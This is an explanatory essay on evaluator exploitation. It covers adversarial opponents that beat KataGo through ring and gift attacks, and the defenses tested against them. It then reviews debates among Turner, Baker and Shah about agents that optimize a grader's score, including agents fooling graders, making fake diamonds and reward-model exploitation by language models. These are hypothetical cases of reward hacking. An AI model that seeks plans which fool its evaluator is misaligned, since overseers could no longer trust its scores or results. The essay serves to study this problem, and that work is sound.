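The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance because each row covers 50 games.

### The error with circular groups

The opponent plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes how it beats KataGo. The opponent builds a small group, KataGo surrounds that group with a ring of stones, and the opponent then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. Its predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

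The lines that KataGo chose are exploitable plans, since it rated them above moves that would have saved the ring. They also show why search helps so little. If the value network misjudges every position until just before the capture, a search that stops earlier averages evaluations that share the same error.

Two other superhuman programs share the flaw. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against superhuman programs.

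People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the trained opponent's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. *Human games* records his win against KataGo at 100,000 visits. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its claim on such results. The dispute is partly about what "superhuman" means, since KataGo beats the best humans in ordinary games, where these rings hardly ever appear.

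Dimension explains little here, because humans play on the same board, with the same enormous number of legal positions, and a novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault inside the network. They compared two positions that differ by one stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. The network's internal activity was similar up to its 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places.

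### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent for about 1,150 more GPU-days, after which it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

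In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense after KataGo had trained with it for longer, along with two others. For the second, they alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then the opponent trained against the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a program from scratch with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

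For each defense, they trained new opponents against the finished program.

| Defended program | New opponent | Program's visits per move | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
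| KataGo after nine rounds | last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | opponent trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | the same separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | original opponent, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked.

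In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then has to capture one stone back, but the capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. Training the opponent that uses this attack took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

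Nine rounds of attack and defense gave KataGo some protection. With enough search, each version beat the opponent it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The separately trained opponent won 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original opponent against the undefended program. But the last opponent in the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Its training took about a quarter of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It also used a ring, with a smaller group inside. People barely notice such differences and defend against all the variants equally easily, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately. Agrawal and colleagues' world models behaved similarly on PointMaze, where retraining on the planner's own plans did not shrink the gap between model and simulator.

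Switching to a transformer network did not remove the flaw. The transformer program had trained only on its own games and played at about the level of top human professionals, but at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original opponent, which had never trained against it. It misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the flaw. A program whose only opponent shares its strength and its way of judging positions may never try the moves that would expose a shared mistake.

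### Whether any program now withstands such attacks

No published result seems to show a Go program that withstands an opponent freshly trained against it. The most encouraging recent figure comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The original opponent's success rate fell from 70% against a purely convolutional network to 24% against the mixed one. These were 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, according to the full version of the paper. The researchers did not train a new opponent, and every defense in Tseng and colleagues' study also did well against old opponents. Both networks had learned from human games, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether self-play causes the flaw.

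KataGo's main self-play run began in November 2020, according to its training page, and was still improving the program in October 2025. The release that month added an experimental memory for positions that the search evaluates correctly only after a user has led it down the right line. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025, and Go networks in general are weak at judging very large groups. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an opponent against the newest networks.

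Both groups of researchers suggest training against a population of different opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with two such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Both methods made players harder to exploit than single-player training did, but an opponent trained specifically against each finished player still learned to win more than half of its games.

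### Proposers trained with and against the evaluator

The misjudged positions had always been reachable through legal play, but neither more than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play nor several years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had exposed them. Such overvaluations were presumably very rare in self-play. The trained opponent caused them in nearly every game, although the evaluator and the plan space were the same and only the proposer had changed.

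An attack's success depends on whether the evaluator is still being trained. In self-play, the value network trains on the games it loses, so a trick that beats it soon stops working. If the network is frozen, the trick keeps working, and the opponent can improve it over thousands of games. An attack may also require a long run of moves that look bad before it succeeds, and an opponent trained from random weights has no initial bias against such moves.

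*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured how much training with the evaluator helps in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training opponents against frozen versions of one self-play program. Such an opponent earned about one unit per round against a version from early in training and about a quarter of a unit against much later versions. More self-play made the program less exploitable but did not eliminate its weaknesses.

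Finding the errors also takes far more computing than correcting them. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers therefore propose looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing, and for training methods that let a program generalize from a few attacks.

### How far an opponent resembles a planner

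Like the trained opponent, a planner that searches a fixed world model can try many candidates against an evaluator that does not learn from the attempts. Neither needs access to the evaluator's internals.

But the opponent and a planner have different goals. The opponent trains on the real result of each game, so it learns which of KataGo's judgments are false, whereas a planner in real use has only the scores. If someone trained a player to reach positions that KataGo rates as winning, most of those positions would really be winning, and the player might become good at Go. The opponent is closer to a tester with a simulator, who can look for overvalued plans directly. Its success shows that exploitable plans exist and that a search aimed at them can find them, but not how often a search for high scores would end at one.

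The opponent also uses far more computation than most planners. Its training took 2,200 GPU-days and produced one strategy that works in almost every game, while CEM starts afresh on each problem and scores 9,000 plans. The opponent also chooses half of the moves, so it can lead KataGo towards a position that KataGo would not have reached alone. The delivery robot has no opponent leading it into the underpass, but a planner that searches hard for high scores may find a route there without one.

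KataGo's own search is a closer counterpart to a planner, because it uses the value network's scores to choose moves. More search made KataGo harder to beat, whereas on Wall a longer search gave CEM worse plans. One likely reason is that KataGo's search uses the true rules and, near the end of a game, the true result. Another is that, on the opponent's turns, it looks for the reply that most lowers KataGo's estimate. The search therefore tests an overrated line against these replies before KataGo plays it, and CEM has no comparable step.

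This protection is incomplete even without a hostile opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a comparison of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with perfect endgame play. The program usually chose the best move more often when it searched deeper, but in some positions the network's first choice was correct and a small search replaced it with a mistake.

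## An agent that chooses which plans to consider

KataGo chooses which lines of play to examine using a formula that its developers wrote. A more capable agent might decide for itself what to think about, how widely to search for a better plan and when to stop. None of the experiments on planners used such an agent, so conclusions about this case rest on arguments.

The plan space here is everything the agent could do over a long period. The evaluator is the agent's own judgment of a plan, or its prediction of someone else's judgment. The proposer is the agent's own thinking, which may include knowledge of how the evaluator works.

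### An actor that aims only at high grades

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that two common designs for such agents are doomed. In one, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims only for a high grade. In the other, the designers fix a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility of all possible plans. Their example is an agent built to make diamonds. The argument has four steps.

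1. If the agent can choose among several actions at each moment and plans far ahead, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.
2. Any grader that people can build makes mistakes. With so many plans, some will get an excellent grade without producing diamonds.
3. An actor that aims only at grades has no reason to prefer a plan that really makes diamonds over one that fools the grader and scores higher.
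4. A capable enough actor will find a plan that fools the grader.

They apply this to very careful graders. Suppose the graders are people who can spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some long sequence of commands would still impair their thinking and make them stop early and write down a huge number. Or suppose the grader is a program that predicts the world 100 years ahead and counts the diamonds in it. The plan with the highest grade might make diamonds that last only until the count, or its grade might depend on an error in the prediction.

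Turner and Baker expect the same trouble with simple goals such as planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, so they blame the design rather than the difficulty of describing the goal. They personally estimate a probability of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% that nobody will do so even with a grader somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

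The argument rests on the size of the plan space and the fallibility of graders. It does not use the theorems on adversarial examples, since it involves no distance between plans and no assumption about how plans are spread through the space. Size alone proves little. If a random plan had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of fooling the delivery robot's evaluator, about 10⁴⁰ of the robot's 10¹⁴⁰ possible plans would fool it, but if the chance were 10⁻¹⁵⁰, probably none would. A grader that gives one listed plan a score of 1 and every other plan a score of 0 has no exploitable plans in a space of any size, provided the listed plan is good. Turner accepts this exception, and his claim covers graders that have to judge plans their designers could not have written themselves.

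If the agent picks at random among the plans with top grades, it favors shorter tricks for persuading the grader, because more plans contain them. If a trick fixes 20 fewer of the robot's 200 commands, it leaves 20 more commands free, so about 95 trillion times as many plans contain it. A random pick would therefore almost always contain the shorter trick, however drastic it was. Turner and Baker point out that building a second AI system to persuade the grader may take fewer steps than persuading it directly. Picking at random may therefore be no safer than taking the single best plan. This argument applies only if the agent draws evenly from all top-graded plans, which a proposer that imitates couriers does not do.

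### The two children

Turner and Baker use a parable to illustrate the difference between aiming at a plan's grade and aiming at its results. A mother who wants her son to take school seriously can shape what he cares about in one of two ways. He can become *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or *evaluation-child*, who cares about choosing plans that his mother would rate highly for hard work and good behavior.

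At first both boys do their homework. Then evaluation-child learns more about his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became extremely intelligent, he might discover a meaningless pattern of marks on a blackboard that his model of her rates at 10 million, while ordinary plans get an 8 or a 9. Value-child could discover the pattern too, but drawing it involves no schoolwork, so he has no reason to look for it.

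Value-child makes and compares plans. Turner describes him arriving at school, where his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the game will still be on his mind in math class and that he will learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks off. He used this prediction to choose, but he was trying to learn math, not to find a highly rated plan. Turner later clarified that his criticism applies to agents that optimize only or mainly for the grade, not to agents that merely use grades along the way.

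Value-child can still choose a terrible plan. A commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him work harder, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that value-child does not search for such mistakes.

The concession matters for the delivery robot, which aims at fast delivery and will consider the underpass because it looks like a fast route and the robot does not know about the locked gate. A search for good plans can therefore find the underpass, though it is unlikely to find anything like the pattern on the blackboard. Aiming at results protects an agent from plans that nobody would consider except for their score, but it gives no special protection against plans that resemble good ones, such as CEM's failing plans on Cube, which combined ordinary actions.

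An agent with several goals may also mislead itself through motivated reasoning. In another of Turner's examples, a person's taste for luxury leads them to plan to buy a golden laptop and to justify the purchase as a way to help the economy, which appeals to their wish to help others. Turner conjectures that a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle such conflicts between its goals.

### Where the few plans come from

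Turner and Baker regard the optimizer's curse as mild in everyday planning. Someone who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may reject the best one, but the mistake won't be fatal. Turner and Baker think people overestimate the plans that come to mind in everyday planning only slightly. Having few options helps, but the errors also have to be small, and their evidence for that is everyday experience.

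Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that whether considering only two or three plans offers protection depends on how those plans were generated. Someone who ran CEM three times and compared the results would consider only three plans, but each would have come from a long search that favored whatever the model overrated. Shah argues that a capable agent's few ideas must also result from strong selection, because plans that achieve difficult things do not turn up by chance. That selection may have favored something slightly different from good outcomes.

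He also argues that a grader only has to be robust enough that the actor it faces cannot exploit its remaining errors. If very few plans fool the grader, an actor that draws a modest number of plans at random will seldom draw one of them. A grader could also examine more than the finished plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the grader could learn little from the sequence alone, but it might learn what the sequence is for from the reasoning that led to it. Shah would also want the grader to reject any plan to make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

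Turner and Baker had already considered improving the actor and the grader together. They answer that judging plans is easier than making them only when the plans are honest, and that an actor which knows how it will be graded can design plans to exploit that knowledge. A forum commenter who shared their view added that the actor will choose to fool the grader unless some plan for strengthening the grader scores higher than every plan that fools it. This is again the condition for an exploitable plan, applied to plans that would change the grader.

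Shah's most general objection concerns how anyone would produce a value-child. Suppose the people training a diamond-making agent sometimes reward it for holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, because they mistake the picture for real diamonds. The agent may come to care about pictures of diamonds, and greater intelligence will then make it better at producing them. The parable compares a boy whose upbringing went exactly as planned with a mother whose judgment is flawed. Shah thinks flawed graders and wrongly trained values both arise because it is hard to judge what a model's plans really do, so an argument against one design has to show that the alternative avoids this difficulty.

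Turner answers that values do not need to be as precise as a grader. His follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that an agent's values steer its search, so the search is not directed against them. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away from the house. In another example, one person loves white diamonds and another loves pink ones, but both would make diamonds. These examples show that a value can have gaps and still lead to good results. They do not address Shah's case, in which the value has no gap but is directed at pictures.

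*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) draws a related distinction between the main system, which developers will eventually deploy, and the helper systems they use to align it. It treats vulnerable helpers as the greater concern, because the main system may learn to exploit them and end up with the wrong aims. A main system that is aligned but exploitable would not necessarily be dangerous. This fits both Turner's claim about agents that already have good values and Shah's concern about the graders people use to instill those values.

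Shah and the commenter who had defended Turner's side ended up agreeing that it was not obvious which design is more promising. The commenter still preferred giving an agent direct values. Shah leaned toward using a grader for tasks in which people do not yet know what they want, because a grader can reward plans that help them find out.

### Fake diamonds

In another online exchange, someone asked where the pressure on an evaluator's weak points would come from if nobody was attacking it. One commenter, a pessimist on this question, answered that it would come from the agent's own planning module. Suppose an agent has a world model, a network that suggests actions and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation is. A tree search uses all three to select the actions that lead to the highest estimated value. If the value function mistakenly gives some situations very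 high estimates, the search will favor actions that lead to those situations.

An optimist replied that planning is a tool the agent uses for its own goals. An agent that wants diamonds uses its planning module to find out how to get diamonds, and has no interest in a plan that merely gets a high score.

They argued the point with an invented material, the "liemond", a fake diamond that takes far fewer resources to make than a real one but gets the same score from the value function. An agent could therefore earn a far higher total score by making fakes. Both commenters assumed that the agent's idea of a diamond worked well in training, where no fakes were available.

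According to the optimist, nothing in training would lead the agent to consider making fakes. It succeeded in training by looking for diamonds, so it learned to ask questions that lead to them, such as how diamonds form or where people sell them. Fakes need a different manufacturing process, so the agent would not make them by accident while trying to get real ones. It would readily accept a fake that someone handed it, but that does not mean it would think of making one.

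The pessimist thought that a capable agent would come up with the idea anyway. He compared the agent to a person who values saving lives and decides to help people freeze their heads so that a computer can one day simulate their minds. That person had never been rewarded for the idea, but used general reasoning to extend the value to a new kind of case.

The pessimist thinks a changed environment makes the problem worse. In training, the agent may learn to avoid the value function's mistakes, or people may correct them. After deployment, new plans become possible, and the value function makes uncorrected errors in scoring them. Training might even preserve the habit of looking for tricks. Suppose the agent finds a new trick every 100 training steps, and people need 50 steps to correct the value function for each one. During those 50 steps, the high estimates reinforce whatever led to the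 trick, and the correction then changes the value function without removing the habit.

The optimist thought a changed environment requires only ordinary reliability unless there is an attacker. He expected the habit of looking for tricks to gain nothing on balance, while the habits that produce real diamonds would keep growing stronger and displace it. He also expected any competitive agent to keep learning after deployment, including updating its value function, so that finding real diamonds would continue to refine its concept of a diamond. The pessimist accepted that updating the whole agent together could work, but only where people can judge the results. If they cannot tell fakes from real diamonds, further learning may reinforce the production of fakes.

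### Where the two sides part

The optimist granted that an agent that runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest estimated value is optimizing for its value function. So the two commenters disagreed about which designs a capable agent would have, and they discussed several.

The pessimist proposed an agent that picks a possible future *h* with probability

*P*(*h*) = exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*U*(*h*′)/*T*),

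where *U* is the agent's utility for that future, the sum runs over all possible futures *h*′, and *T* is a small number. The optimist agreed that *U* would then have to be free of exploitable errors. The formula is the one for guided diffusion planners with the learned distribution removed, so that every future starts out equally likely. If the robot used it with *T* equal to one minute, the underpass, with a predicted time of 22 minutes, would be about 8,100 times as likely as the bridge at 31.

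The optimist argued that no agent can compare all futures in practice. Instead, an agent would draw some from a generator that had learned from past successes and pick a good one. He imagined drawing 10,000 pictures from a generator of realistic faces and keeping the five that a flawed face classifier scored highest. He would bet that all five would be faces. The pessimist agreed that this could be safe if fooling the classifier took more selection than 10,000 draws provide, the same condition that limits best-of-n.

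The optimist and the pessimist never settled the case of an actor-critic agent. In this design, a critic network estimates value, and an actor network learns to favor the actions the critic scores highly. The actor can then choose actions without the critic. The optimist said that the agent never met fakes in training, so the critic's error about them never affected the actor. The pessimist supposed instead that the critic slightly overrates blue diamonds. The actor would learn to favor blue ones, and if it later found a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds.

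During training, the critic's bias toward blue affected its scores and so could shape the actor's habits, but its error about fakes had no effect on the scores. An actor may therefore inherit only the errors that affected those scores, unless it reasons explicitly about what would score highly. The two commenters still disagreed about whether a highly capable actor would reason this way. The pessimist saw no reason to expect an actor's imperfect copy of the critic to miss exactly the plans the critic gets wrong.

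### An evaluator that knows its own flaws

A commenter named Vivek described how an agent that can think about its own thinking might protect itself from bad plans that its evaluator overrates. The agent is trying to satisfy some ideal standard, and its evaluator roughly estimates how well a plan meets that standard. Searching a vast number of plans and carrying out the one with the highest score is itself a plan, so the evaluator can score it. If that score accounts for the evaluator's tendency to overrate some bad plans, the wide search gets a low score, and the agent does something else.

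The robot can do this calculation. Suppose it expects a wide search to find either a genuine route of 25 minutes or an overvalued one that really takes 90. The bridge takes 30. If *q* is the chance of ending up with the overvalued route, the wide search is worthwhile only if

25(1 − *q*) + 90*q* < 30,

which means that *q* must be below about 7.7%. The robot does not need to know which route is overvalued. It needs only a fair estimate of how often a wide search goes wrong.

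The same flawed evaluator supplies this estimate, so the estimate may also be wrong. In the exchange about fake diamonds, the pessimist doubted that a rule against plans that break the value function would work any better in new situations than the value function itself. If the robot's true *q* is 20% but it estimates 2%, it will search widely, confident that it has checked.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a single question about how to search was not picked from billions of questions for having the most inflated answer. An evaluator that is usually right about ordinary matters may be right about this one too. A commenter on the same question illustrated this with a genie that offers someone a 30,000-word book, perfectly designed to convince its reader that it contains the solution to a hard problem. The person's judgment would fail once they started reading, but they can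 distrust the book before opening it. The agent loses this protection if it also compares thousands of search methods and takes the one with the best score, because it may then pick the method whose risks it most underestimates.

The robot can also learn its *q* from experience, by comparing predicted times with actual ones. Another commenter said that people judge things both in advance and in hindsight, and discover their errors when the two judgments disagree, as when someone expects to like coffee but dislikes the taste. Comparing times would reveal the locked gate. An agent that makes fake diamonds would find no mistake to learn from, because it scores them as highly after making them as before.

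Self-knowledge also helps an agent only if the agent treats its scores as estimates of something else. Evaluation-child's goal is a high rating from his model of his mother, so he does not see a plan that fools the model as a failure. Shah made a similar point about agents that do not reflect on their grader at all, which have no notion of anything the grade could be wrong about.

Shah added that an agent that cares about the right thing can still gradually loosen its own standard. He imagined an agent with so many diamond factories that even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth having. It finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities, and must decide whether the product still counts as diamond. If it allowed another 0.1% of impurities in each of 100 such decisions, the product would end up about 90% pure. No single decision looks like a search for errors, but the agent's desire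 for efficiency always favors loosening the standard. The defender of direct values replied that an agent that cares about diamonds would notice the danger and commit to a limit in advance. That reply again relies on the agent to judge correctly where the danger lies.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could test the disagreement over fake diamonds with two agents in a simulation. Both would learn to collect diamonds in a world without fakes. One agent's frozen value function would score fakes as diamonds, and the other's would score them as worthless. The researchers would then give both agents an easy way to make fakes and record how often each agent considers making them and how often it does.

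If the two agents considered fakes equally often, the error in the value function would not be attracting the search, which is what the optimist predicts. If the agent with the flawed value function considered fakes more often, and the difference grew with more capable agents, that would favor the pessimist. To distinguish honest mistakes from aiming at the score, the researchers would then tell that agent that its fakes are not diamonds, while its value function continued to score them highly. The agent should stop making fakes if it wants diamonds and continue if it wants the score.

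The argument about self-knowledge needs a different test, in which an agent chooses how many plans to compare before acting and has reason to distrust its evaluator. The results would support Turner if the agent stopped near the point where further search began to make the real outcomes worse, and would count against him if it kept searching because it underestimated its own errors. Repeating the test in a changed environment, with and without further learning, would show whether the agent's caution carries over.

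It is unclear whether anyone has run either test, and the experiments on planners from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence. CEM's results on Wall fit Turner and Baker's warning about searching for high scores, and CEM produced them without understanding its evaluator. But CEM cannot decide to stop early or to distrust a plan. During self-play, KataGo presumably had little reason to enter the positions that it misjudged, as the optimist would expect. It lost almost every game once a new opponent led it into them, which is what the pessimist would expect from a changed environment.

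Language models that learn from a reward model are closer to the actor-critic case, since training can teach them to exploit a scorer's errors even though they never consult the scorer when they write. Turner sets training aside and considers only what a finished agent aims at. But a capable agent would presumably acquire its habits of thought through training, and the scores used in training could favor plans that fool the scorer long before the agent can reflect on them.
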